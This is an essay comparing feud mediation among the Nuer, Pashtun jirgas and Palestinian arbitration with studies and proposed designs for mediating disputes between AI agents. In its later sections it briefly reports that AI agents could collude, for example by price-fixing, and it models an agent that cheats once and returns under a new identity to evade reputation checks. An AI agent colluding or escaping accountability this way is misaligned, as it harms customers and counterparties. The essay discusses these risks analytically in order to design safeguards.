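Among the Nuer, compensation was easy to obtain when a wife died in her first pregnancy or in childbirth. They held her husband responsible, and the cattle he had given for her became the compensation. Her father already had them, so he did not have to collect anything. A man called the chief of the mats, a role of no particular importance, settled any argument over the number of cattle. It seems that even a minor mediator can succeed when the victim's side holds the payment before the dispute begins.

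In other cases one family had to bargain from a weaker position. In the earlier example of neighbouring villages, the killer's side would pay up to 60 cattle and the dead man's side would accept 30. Suppose instead that the dead man's family has few fighting men. The killer's kin then expect to lose the equivalent of only 15 cattle in a feud, while the dead man's family would lose 40 by taking revenge, instead of 20. Revenge is still worth 50 to the dead man's family, so they would accept as few as 10. The two sides could agree on anything from 10 to 15 cattle, but the customary 40 is far more than the killer's kin would willingly pay. They might promise 40 in front of the chief and stop paying after the first dozen.

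The chief cannot do much about this, because the stronger lineage has little to fear. If he persuades the bereaved family to take 12 cattle, he may save several lives, but he also lets a strong lineage kill for little compensation.

Some families could not pay at all. Pendle describes how rinderpest, a cattle disease, spread through southern Sudan from the late 1880s, while raids took more cattle. Smallpox added to the shortage, because a family whose men died without sons had to use its remaining cattle to marry wives in their names. In Pendle's view, the poorest people could no longer make peace, and revenge became their only possible response to a killing. Families in the Pinyudo refugee camp faced a similar shortage a century later.

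### How a government turned priests into officials

In the 1920s the Anglo-Egyptian government began to administer the country around the Bilnyang and its connected rivers, where the western Nuer and the Dinka meet. It claimed the right to settle every grievance and treated revenge as a crime. Its officers appointed chiefs, and among the Dinka they often chose priests called *baany e biith*, who had settled feuds much as leopard-skin chiefs did. These priests had backed their rulings with their own curses. As government chiefs they relied on the government's guns instead, and when their courts needed an oath they sent the parties to priests who held no office.

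Nyaruac, a Nuer prophetess, gave sanctuary to people fleeing the chiefs' courts, and the local government chief was too afraid of her to go after them. He kept urging her family to take over the chieftaincy. She refused for a long time, fearing that her divinity's power and the government's, once joined, could never be separated again, but eventually her brother became chief. Soon afterwards she went blind, and people took this as a sign that she had lost power by joining the government.

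The new courts could reach people whom the old mediators could not. By the 1940s the government was holding regular courts and chiefs' meetings on the border between the western Nuer and Dinka. Similar policies farther east allowed Nuer to call their conflict with the Dinka an occasional feud, which people could settle. They had earlier called it war. This is fairly strong evidence that the limits in the table came partly from the lack of anyone backed by force.

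But officials also fixed the number of cattle and often took some for the government. The payment had to be large enough to marry a wife for the dead man. When it fell short, his relatives still had to accept it or face punishment, and they did not consider the matter closed. Pendle thinks such payments often only postponed revenge for a generation.

The government also gained from unequal compensation. A Dinka family received thirty cattle for a death and a Nuer family forty to fifty. Officials did not want Nuer to think a Dinka life was worth less, so they fined a Nuer who killed a Dinka another ten or twenty cattle. The killer's side then paid about the same for either victim, but the Dinka family still received thirty and the government kept the fine.

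### Guns and armies

Many young Nuer and Dinka acquired guns in Sudan's second civil war, which began in 1983. The anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson, whose fieldwork Pendle draws on, found Nuer asking whether killing a stranger still polluted the killer. Riek Machar, then a rebel commander, told her he had tried to persuade people that deaths in a "government war" had no spiritual consequences.

A Nuer killer went to the leopard-skin chief within hours because he feared the dead man's blood. If a soldier believed Machar, he could eat and drink as usual after a battle and had no reason to visit a chief who would ask him for cattle. Many people did not believe him. Some elders in Koch, in the western Nuer country, later blamed the continuing violence on pollution so severe that priests could not remove it.

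Pendle saw both attitudes at peace talks in Addis Ababa in May 2014, five months into South Sudan's civil war. Politicians and generals from the two sides lined up together at a hotel buffet while their soldiers went on fighting. One general joked that his leaders had sent him there to fatten him up for the battlefield. In a cheaper hotel nearby, many of the invited chiefs timed their meals to avoid eating with chiefs from the other side. They were polite to each other and attended the same meetings, but there were deaths between them that nobody had settled.

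The chiefs accepted that killing creates a debt, which left more room for a mediator than the commanders' behaviour did, even though the chiefs' behaviour looks more hostile. The commanders behaved as if killing created no debt. Pendle cites an estimate that the war had caused more than 400,000 excess deaths by 2018.

Southern leaders had not reopened the border courts between the western Nuer and the Dinka after the previous war either, though the 2005 peace agreement gave them their own government. Chiefs told Pendle that the government in Juba, the southern capital, had not given permission. Pendle argues that leaders there found divided communities easier to recruit from, which is plausible but hard to prove. Without the courts, people on both sides had no way to claim compensation from each other. In May 2012 a rebel force from the Nuer side killed over a hundred people in a dawn raid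 on the Dinka of Gogrial and took thousands of cattle.

The new government also tried to disarm civilians, but Hutchinson and Pendle report that it did this unevenly and then failed to protect the communities that had given up their guns. Officials could hand confiscated weapons to their own people, and many families sold cattle to buy new guns. Disarming only one side removes the other side's main reason to negotiate, so a campaign meant to reduce violence made some feuds harder to settle.

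Soldiers did not respect sanctuary the way avengers once had. The prophet Gatdeang kept a homestead where people from any side could take refuge, as leopard-skin chiefs used to do. In about 2011, during a disarmament campaign, government forces opened fire at his cattle camp and wounded one of his sons. After independence in 2011, the government forbade chiefs to refer cases to prophets or anyone else outside the state, although its own courts were barely working. Many chiefs and families went to the prophetess Nyachol anyway.

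### The jirga since 2021

The Taliban, who returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, have a ministry for borders and tribal affairs that promotes jirgas. Its department in Ghazni province says it used them to resolve 300 disputes and feuds in three years, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *300 disputes settled through jirgas in Ghazni over past 3 years* (2026). In Khost province, elders and religious scholars ended a 57-year quarrel between two families that had killed one person and cost both families a great deal of money. Pajhwok Afghan News' *Khost families end 57-year-old feud* (2026) reports that an official called the settlement the province's 120th successful reconciliation. Government officials, scholars and elders settled a feud between two tribes in Uruzgan that had killed 16 people in 16 years, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Uruzgan tribes end 16-year feud* (2026).

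These settlements may well have saved lives, but the figures come from the officials who take credit for the settlements. The figures omit failed attempts and settlements that later broke down. The mediators were also backed by a government that imprisons and flogs people, so a family that refused them faced a risk that no Nuer family faced when it refused a chief.

Across the border, Pakistan governed its tribal districts until 2018 under a colonial regulation that let a government officer appoint the jirga and punish a whole tribe for one man's offence. That year it merged the districts into the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, which brought them under ordinary courts. Many people there still prefer jirgas, and in 2025 the federal government set up a committee to consider giving them an official role again.

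In Mansehra, a district of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province outside the old tribal belt, killers took a young couple to a deserted place and murdered them on the orders of a jirga, according to Express News' *مانسہرہ میں دلخراش واقعہ* (2026). A jirga may be unable to command a large clan, but it can have individuals killed if their own relatives or neighbours are willing to carry out its orders.

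Tribal leaders in Sindh, in southern Pakistan, also hold jirgas, though most of them are not Pashtun. In 2026, one jirga ended a feud between the Jatoi and the Mahar, which had killed 63 people, with a payment of 185 million rupees (The Express Tribune, *63 lives later, Jatoi-Mahar feud ends with Rs185m settlement*, 2026). That is about three million rupees per death if the money covered all of them, but the jirga may have offset one side's deaths against the other's.

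Bangwar (2026) argues in *The jirga industry's hidden tragedies* that such leaders have a financial interest in feuds. They charge both sides for help and influence with the police, then charge again for a jirga, which they hold only after long fighting. The outcome usually leaves one side resentful enough to start again. Bangwar reports that tribal feuds killed 249 people in eight months in one division of Sindh, though the figures given for its five districts add up to 255.

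Bangwar wrote this three weeks after gunmen murdered a cousin, and does not say where the numbers come from. But the incentive Bangwar describes is easy to believe. Long talks use up a leopard-skin chief's food, but a leader whom both sides pay during the fighting earns more the longer it lasts.

### Women and girls as payment

Some Pashtun families give a girl in marriage to settle a killing, a practice called *baad* in Afghanistan and *swara* in Pakistan. The bargaining model explains why. Suppose the killer's side can raise money worth only 20 cattle, and the dead man's side will take no less than 30. A marriage that the dead man's side values at 15 makes up the difference. Both families are then better off than they would be in a feud, but neither has had to count what the girl loses. She goes to live with the dead man's family, who may punish her for the killing.

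Mediation is usually legitimate because people have the right to refuse. Here the two families have that right, but the girl does not. She is also unlikely to have anyone to speak for her, since jirga members are nearly always men.

Both state and Islamic authorities have condemned giving girls and women in marriage to settle feuds. Pakistan made it a crime in 2004 and raised the penalties in 2011, and its Federal Shariat Court ruled in 2021 that it is contrary to Islam. Islamic law treats blood money as a payment of property and generally requires an adult bride's consent. It also entitles her to a marriage gift, which a girl handed over as a payment is unlikely to receive. Afghanistan outlawed the practice, known there as *baad*, in 2009, and the Taliban's leader issued a decree against giving women away to make peace in December 2021. In a ruling on a related custom, Pakistan's Supreme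 Court said that no jirga or tradition can deprive women of their inheritance, according to Dunya News' *No Jirga or tradition can snatch right to inheritance, SC rules* (2026).

These laws are hard to enforce, because the people who would normally report a crime against a girl are the relatives who gave her away. The family that received her has no reason to report it either.

One defense of the jirga is that the marriages save lives by making the two families relatives. This may be true in some cases, but nobody seems to have checked whether feuds that end in a marriage restart less often than those that end in money. The general evidence that intermarriage prevents fighting is also weak. Even if intermarriage did work, the families could arrange a marriage between two adults who wanted it.

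A better defence of the jirga is that *baad* is not essential to it. Most jirgas settle disputes over land, debts or injuries without it, and elders can agree to give it up. Wardak, who defended the jirga with Braithwaite, has also proposed linking jirgas to the state courts, with a human rights body to check their decisions. Defenders add that the courts are often corrupt and that prison does not end a feud. These points support reforming the jirga rather than abolishing it, but the human rights body would need a state behind it to overturn a decision. A mediator without coercive power cannot protect a girl from her own family when both sides want the deal.

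Women can lose out even when nobody gives them away. Welchman examines two Palestinian cases from 2005 in which the victim was a woman or girl and only men took an active part in the settlement. In one case, hooded gunmen in Gaza shot dead Yusra al-Azami, a young woman returning from an outing with her sister and their fiancés. Local statements blamed members of Hamas, the Islamist movement, which was then preparing for elections. An arbitration committee found that the killing was accidental and that the gunmen had acted on their own. It ordered a payment of 25,000 Jordanian dinars and thanked Hamas for helping to uncover the truth.

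The families signed a statement that they had reconciled without any pressure and asked the authorities to release the men in custody. But a French-language article reported that her family had not agreed to an earlier offer of blood money and had accepted arbitration at Hamas's insistence. If so, Hamas, which had an armed wing and an interest in the outcome, pushed a grieving family into the process that cleared the group.

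In the West Bank case, a young man chased a girl who had refused to get into his car. Her father represented her before a Bedouin judge, who charged the offender for every metre of the 1,500-metre chase, a total of 1.28 million dinars, and added 300,000 for her lost sandals, fallen shawl and fright. The judge then began to waive parts of the award, as is customary, so the men were giving up money they had awarded for a wrong done to her. The offender's side paid 100,000 dinars on the spot.

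### A feud never ends

Nuer also told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends", whatever the chief said at the closing ceremony. The dead man's kin married a wife in his name, and the Nuer called her son a *gat ter*, a child of feud. So part of the burden of the peace passed to a boy who was not yet born and would grow up hearing that he ought to avenge a man he had never met.

How seriously people meant a settlement depended on the distance between the two sides. Evans-Pritchard thought that between large sections of a tribe, a settled feud differed little from an unsettled one, because either way people stayed hostile but rarely attacked each other. A settlement was much more likely to last within a village or between close neighbours.

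When the killer was a neighbour, the families also spoke to the ghost differently. Instead of promising revenge, they explained that they had received the cattle and could not take a life for the dead man, because if relatives and neighbours kept up a feud, nobody would be left alive.

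## Mediators tested among AI agents

Researchers have tested delegate and persuading mediators with AI agents. A delegate mediator acts for any agent that hands over its decision, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand. A persuading mediator only talks to the disputants and proposes terms, much as a leopard-skin chief did. Delegate mediators have done well, though only in simple games with fixed payoffs. Persuading mediators have been tested in more realistic disputes, where they have helped less.

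### Handing over the decision

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the theory of delegate mediators in a 2009 paper. Any player may ask the mediator to act for it. The mediator then chooses moves for the players who asked, and the others choose their own. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that players need to tell the mediator only that they are joining, and that more detailed messages would not make any further outcomes possible. So this mediator, unlike one who hears confidential reports, receives no private information from the players.

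In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without a mediator, each agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

The game now has a mediator that cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows one agent's points for each combination of moves.

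| This agent's move | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects | Other agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns an agent less than defecting. If the other agent does not delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish agent would have done anyway. If the other agent also delegates, both get 2 instead of 1.

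Delegating is safe because of how the mediator acts when only one agent delegates. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, an agent that stayed out and defected would get 3 and leave the delegator with 0, so a selfish agent would not delegate. The sample instructions in *CoopEval* include a mediator with this flaw.

Even the good mediator does not guarantee cooperation. An agent that is certain the other will defect gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or defects, so two agents that both expect defection have no reason to switch to delegating.

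Some games also make delegating a little risky. In the study's trust game, an investor has put 1 dollar into a partner's business and can add 4 more. The business multiplies the money by four, and the partner, who does not see the investor's choice, either shares the proceeds equally or keeps them. If the investor adds the money and the partner shares, each ends up with 10 dollars. But if only the investor delegates, the mediator does not add the 4 dollars. If the partner then shares anyway, the investor ends up with 6 dollars instead of the 10 he would have had by adding the money himself. Delegating is still the investor's best choice if he expects the partner to delegate too.

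### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues used these two games and two others. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally among all three.

The players were six large language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games, to keep the models from simply recalling the textbook answers. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

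Each model proposed a rule for a mediator, such as "defect if one player delegates, cooperate if two do", and the models in that game then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes became the mediator, and a random draw broke ties. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 per cent of the proposed rules would have made it worthwhile for each player to delegate if the others did. Because the models voted, one good proposal could be enough to give the group a good mediator.

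The study compared mediation with three other arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners each time and saw records of their partners' past moves. Under a contract, players agreed on payments that depended on each player's move. The scores below are averages over all four games, where 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates.

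| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best, but they depend on enforcement that feuding families did not have. Once every player had signed, the game automatically transferred points away from any player that defected, whereas the mediator could not take anything from anyone.

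Reputation did surprisingly badly, and it did worse with longer records that also showed what each partner's earlier partners had done. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. The medieval judge's simple record of unpaid judgments would be much easier to act on than a list of past moves.

Mediation worked best in the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored 0.83, and worst in the public goods game, where it scored 0.47. The public goods game has three players, who are harder to bring together than two. If only two of them contribute to the pool, each of those two gets 1 point back, the same as if nobody had contributed, so one player's refusal removes the benefit for the other two.

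The weaker models account for much of the shortfall. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move and then chose partly at random "to stay unpredictable". All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may delegate more reliably, since the mistakes came mostly from models that reasoned badly about the game.

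### When better-scoring models spread

People will presumably replace AI agents that earn little with ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how this would change the mix of models. They started with equal shares of the six models, raised the share of those that scored above average, lowered the share of the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Without any arrangement, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost ground to models that exploited it. With a mediator, the models that failed to delegate lost ground instead, and the average rose to 1.00. Selection of this kind therefore favours cooperation only if the agents already have a good way to cooperate.

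This was a calculation from the models' existing scores, and no model learned or changed its behaviour. It also assumes that nobody introduces a new model. In a real market, new agents would keep arriving, and some would be as erratic as GPT-4o.

A high score also reflects only the players' interests, and their cooperation can harm other people. In the traveller's dilemma, the sellers cooperate fully when both name the highest price. For their customers, this would be price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use such arrangements to collude. A Pashtun jirga has a similar weakness when two families settle a killing by giving away a girl who has no say in the matter.

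### How a delegate differs from a chief

Agents don't have to use a delegate mediator, just as Nuer families didn't have to use a leopard-skin chief. But a family could listen to the chief for weeks and still refuse to settle, or accept the settlement and later stop sending cattle. An agent that has delegated can do neither, because the mediator controls its move.

Pashtun disputants come closer when they give their elders full authority, but one who dislikes the result can still reject it and lose his deposit. To give a chief as much control as a delegate mediator has, the killer's family would have had to hand him its cattle and the dead man's family its spears. If he held both, he would have delivered the cattle. Otherwise, he would have returned whatever he had received. No family could have completely given up its ability to take revenge this way, because it could always find another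 spear. Likewise, an AI agent can hand over a decision only if it has no other way to act on the matter.

The delegate mediator also relies on a threat. When only one agent delegates, the mediator defects against the other. It has no force of its own and uses the move that the delegating agent gave it. In a Nuer feud, too, the threat came from the families, not the chief.

A stronger threat can discourage agents from using a mediator. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) tested two mediators in a game where two agents gather apples beside a polluted river and can fire a beam that makes the other lose points. The agents were not language models and learned by trial and error. At the start of each game, each agent could hand all its later moves to the mediator. If both did, either mediator made them cooperate. If only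 one did, the gentler mediator let both agents play as they would have without it, while the other mediator punished the agent that had stayed out.

The agents learned to delegate to the gentler mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. Early on, when one agent delegated to it, the other usually did not, and punishing the other agent also reduced the delegating agent's own reward. In theory, a threat of punishment can support cooperation once everyone delegates, but these agents never reached that point.

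### Persuasion with simulated disputants

Talk alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, as the earlier example of two feuding families showed. A mediator who relies on persuasion can help only when both sides could gain from a deal that they would then keep. Researchers have mostly tested such mediators on disputes of this kind, and they have mostly used AI models to play the human disputants, because real disputes are private and volunteers are expensive.

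The broadest test is *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026). It uses real conflicts collected from the web, including commercial, medical, legal and international ones, which a language model rewrote as scenarios. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played every disputant. Each disputant had private aims, priorities and a fallback, all hidden from the mediator. The test includes only the 40 scenarios in which the disputants failed to agree in three attempts without a mediator.

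Eight models then took turns as mediator. After each disputant's turn, the mediator could speak or stay silent. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored how far the parties agreed on each topic, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They reported how much of the remaining gap to full agreement the mediator closed. If the parties reached 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator closed a third of the gap.

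GPT-5.4-mini did best, closing 34.4 per cent of the gap on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 33 per cent, and Qwen3-30B came last with 15.7 per cent. In commercial disputes, Qwen3-30B left the parties slightly further apart than they were without a mediator. The two leaders are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, and the researchers did not test the larger versions as mediators, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

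Results depended as much on the kind of dispute as on the mediator. On average, the eight models closed 41 per cent of the gap in commercial disputes and 17 per cent in disputes within an organisation. All of them did worse when both disputants were told to be hot-tempered. When the disputants were told to compete, the share of the gap the models closed fell by 19 to 64 percentage points, depending on the model.

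It fell about as much when the disputants had instructions to put the other side's interests first, which seems odd. The way this is measured may partly explain it. If accommodating disputants reach 0.9 without help and 0.85 with a mediator, the drop of 0.05 counts as a loss of half the remaining gap.

Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B were the fastest to step in after agreement had slipped, but they closed the least of the gap. Mediators helped more towards the end when there were three disputants or a long history, and they helped most when they spoke early if the disputants were competitive or hot-tempered. A Nuer chief, by contrast, waited some weeks for tempers to cool, but a simulated disputant's temper is set by an instruction that stays the same throughout the conversation.

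Yun and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. Experts' ratings of agreement had a correlation of 0.82 with the automatic ones. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of conversations usually picked out the disputant instructed to be more hot-tempered. This shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 can act angry, but not that a mediator who calms it would also calm an angry person.

### Why one simulation found 82 per cent success

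Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They took 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court and had AI models play both the disputants and the mediator. In 82 per cent of the cases, all the disputants accepted the mediator's final proposal.

That figure does not show what the mediator contributed. The main results include no cases without a mediator, so some of the disputants might have settled anyway. The mediator also received facts that the researchers had drawn from the record of how the real dispute was resolved.

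The results depended heavily on what the disputants had instructions to do:

| Instruction to disputants | Success when one disputant followed it | Success when all did |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodate the other side | 88% | 97% |
| Avoid the conflict | 54% | 37% |
| Compete | 29% | 11% |

These numbers fit Evans-Pritchard's view that a settlement depends first on both sides wanting one. But they are weak evidence about people, because a model that is told to compete and then refuses to settle is only following instructions.

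Mediation also succeeded less often when the researchers rewrote the cases to stress misconduct, such as deception (36 per cent), than when they stressed outside causes, such as natural disasters (68 per cent). Accommodating disputants nearly always accepted proposals, but they reported less satisfaction than collaborating ones, scoring 53 out of 100 compared with 61.

### Human sellers and an AI buyer

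Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators in online disputes between a person and an AI. Their 164 volunteers played a seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who said he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews each had posted about the other. Some pairs had GPT-5 as a mediator, others had an untrained human volunteer, and the rest had no mediator. The mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which the parties had not told each other.

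About half of the disputes ended with one side walking away, even though the seller then lost any chance of a bonus of up to 3 dollars. Talks broke down in 47 per cent of the disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Each group had fewer than 60 disputes, so the data are consistent with anything from 25 fewer to 11 more breakdowns per 100 disputes with the AI mediator than with no mediator.

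The AI mediator had a clearer effect on the tone. Another model rated sellers' messages as less angry, fearful and sad after the AI mediator spoke than before, while the human mediators made no detectable difference. The AI mediator also proposed a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. One proposed trade was for the buyer to apologise and the seller to take down the bad review and offer store credit. Hamar mediators, by contrast, settled quarrels without detectably improving friendships.

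### Two AI agents on a power grid

Only one of these persuasion studies had AI agents on both sides that were not pretending to be people. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, control of the same diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. One agent wanted to keep costs down, and the other wanted to save fuel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies. The researchers chose an hour when electricity was expensive. The cost agent wanted to run the generators at full power and drain the batteries, while the reserve agent wanted to leave the generators off and charge the batteries.

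The agents settled the matter in three ways, with 20 trials of each. They negotiated directly, went through an AI mediator, or sent their offers to a program that calculated a compromise by a fixed formula. The table shows how close each agent came to its own best result, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AI mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
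| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation did best overall, with the agents generally finding deals that could not be improved for one without hurting the other. With the mediator, results were steadier and, by the researchers' measure, fairer, but the agents missed some of the possible gains. The two agents' average scores were closer together under direct negotiation, but the researchers judged fairness in each trial, and averages can look balanced even if one agent comes out well ahead in some trials and the other does in the rest.

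In the one set of trials the researchers describe in detail, the agents agreed after five rounds when they talked directly and after nine when they used the mediator. Under the fixed formula they had not agreed after ten rounds, and the program imposed its last compromise.

The formula reduces how much an agent loses by making a concession. Suppose the agents start at +100 and −100 and the program proposes 0. The cost agent then moves to +50 while the reserve agent stays put. A simple average would shift the compromise to −25, penalising the cost agent for conceding. Instead, the program gives more weight to an agent that has moved closer to the last proposal. The cost agent has halved its distance from 0, so its offer counts double, and the new compromise is (2 × 50 − 100) / 3 = 0. The AI mediator also gave more weight to the agent that conceded more.

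These agents had no reputation to protect, unlike a Nuer family deciding whether to accept cattle, and this may be one reason they did well without a mediator. They still had reason to agree. In the mediated version, the cost agent's instructions included a warning that it would "not be considered in the future" if it did not reach agreement within ten rounds.

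## Designing non-coercive dispute settlement for AI agents

The researchers who tested mediators among AI agents supplied the players, payoffs and rules. Firms whose agents trade with strangers have to arrange these themselves, and so far they have only some of them.

Suppose two hotel companies use AI agents to buy supplies. One has too many towels, and its purchasing agent sells 200 of them to the other company's agent for $800. On the delivery date, the driver finds the buyer's loading bay locked and takes the towels to a depot. The buyer's agent wants the $800 back because nothing arrived, but the seller's agent wants the money because the towels were at the door on time. The companies and their figures are invented, but the fees and time limits below come from real rules and drafts.

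The table matches the conditions that helped settle feuds with possible counterparts for agents. "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the human cases that does not appear in the engineering proposals.

| Among people | Among AI agents | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum or a truce | A frozen payment, and no hostile acts by either company's agents | Payment holds exist; the wider truce is an inference |
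| A lineage nobody can change | An identity that is costly to abandon | Registries exist, but forgery is cheap |
| Kin who share the debt | An owner who answers for the agent | Partly built for card payments; otherwise proposed |
| Cattle | Money in escrow, or a deposit | Escrow exists; rules for disputes are drafts |
| A chief from outside both lineages | A mediator independent of both companies and their AI developers | Inference |
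| Private talks with the chief | Confidential reports | Shown in the laboratory |
| Giving way to honour the chief | A promise, made in advance, to accept mediated terms | Inference |
| Shared pastures and marriages | Repeated trade | Depends on the market |

### Freezing the money and the quarrel

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), a software company's draft, proposes holding the buyer's payment until the seller delivers the order or refunds the money. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), another company's draft, proposes rules for disputes. For orders of up to $1,000, the buyer's company has 72 hours to file a dispute, and the money can stay frozen for seven days.

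The details of a freeze can favour one side. In Stone's draft, silence normally counts as approval, so if the buyer's manager is away for those 72 hours, the seller gets the $800. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. In one passage, Stone recommends keeping the money frozen and appointing new arbitrators, but in a table the buyer gets a refund, which would reward a buyer who knocked the arbitrators offline.

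Even with the payment frozen, the buyer's company could retaliate by cancelling unrelated orders, and the seller's by posting dozens of bad reviews. A Bedouin truce protects the killer's relatives as well as the killer, so a truce between AI agents would cover every agent that either company runs. Each company could order its own agents to observe it. Stopping a quarrel that had spread to many companies and platforms would be much harder because no single operator can halt it and nobody has organised a joint procedure, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government.

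### A name that is costly to lose

Unlike a Nuer killer, who could not leave his lineage, an agent can easily change its name. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that two agents are really separate.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can cheat once, give up its good reputation and start again. Suppose the seller's agent sells surplus goods to three companies and earns $20 a month from each. If it values each month's income at 95 per cent of the previous month's, this future trade is worth 60 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $1,140, by the formula used for the value of future peace in a feud. The agent would not give up that trade for one $800 payment. But if it could return under a new name and win back its customers after six months, it would lose only $302, and cheating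 would be profitable.

Existing registries do little to prevent this. ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and review other agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that nobody can secretly rewrite. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Between 59 and 91 per cent of the reviewers behaved like groups of fake accounts, and the median cost of a manipulation was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports a total of about 505,000 reviews by September, from fewer than 22,000 addresses.

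These numbers are a problem for any scheme in which agents punish a cheat by avoiding it. The medieval judge's record worked in theory because a merchant could not return under a new identity. A forged record is also worse than none, because a cheat can use it to ruin an honest rival.

### An owner who answers for the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking agents to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when somebody had a legal claim. Before starting on the towel dispute, a mediator could confirm that the agents acted for two real companies.

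Parts of this exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase the cardholder had authorised. But Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general. They compare the gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates.

Owners could do some of what kin did in a feud, because they have money, expect to stay in business, and can restrain their agents. Under Stone's draft, an agent can report a problem, but only its owner can file a dispute. Owner liability also seems fairer than kin liability, because a company chooses to use an agent and profits from it, while a Nuer killer's cousin had no say in the killing.

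Holding owners responsible for their agents can still be harsh. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly lets its agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Holding owners responsible also does little when they have nothing to lose. A shell company with an empty bank account can't compensate the injured side, just as a killer's family can't if it has no cattle.

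### Something to pay with

When a third party holds the money in escrow until a deal is complete, the debtor cannot stop paying halfway, as a debtor paying in cattle can. But escrow usually covers only the price. If the buyer spent $150 renting towels for the weekend, the $800 in escrow would not cover both that and a full refund. Escrow also would not help if the towels fell apart after the seller had been paid.

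A deposit could cover such losses. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a scheme of deposits, claims and reimbursement to supplement AP2, a protocol that records a user's permission for an agent to buy something but does not define how to settle disputes.

Suppose the seller puts down a $500 deposit, which it forfeits if it cheats. Cheating and returning under a new name would then cost it $802, slightly more than the $800 it would gain. The deposit has to grow with the seller's business, though, because a seller that cheated all three customers at once would gain $2,400 and still lose about $802. Larger deposits also burden honest sellers. If money costs the seller 1 per cent a month, a $500 deposit takes $5 of its monthly $60. Gatta and colleagues show that an agent facing such costs may stay honest but put less effort into its work.

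Another possibility is for someone else to share the cost, as a killer's relatives did. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This would help if the buyer's agent had ordered 2,000 towels by mistake, but it would not settle who was at fault for the locked loading bay.

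### What the mediator knows and keeps to herself

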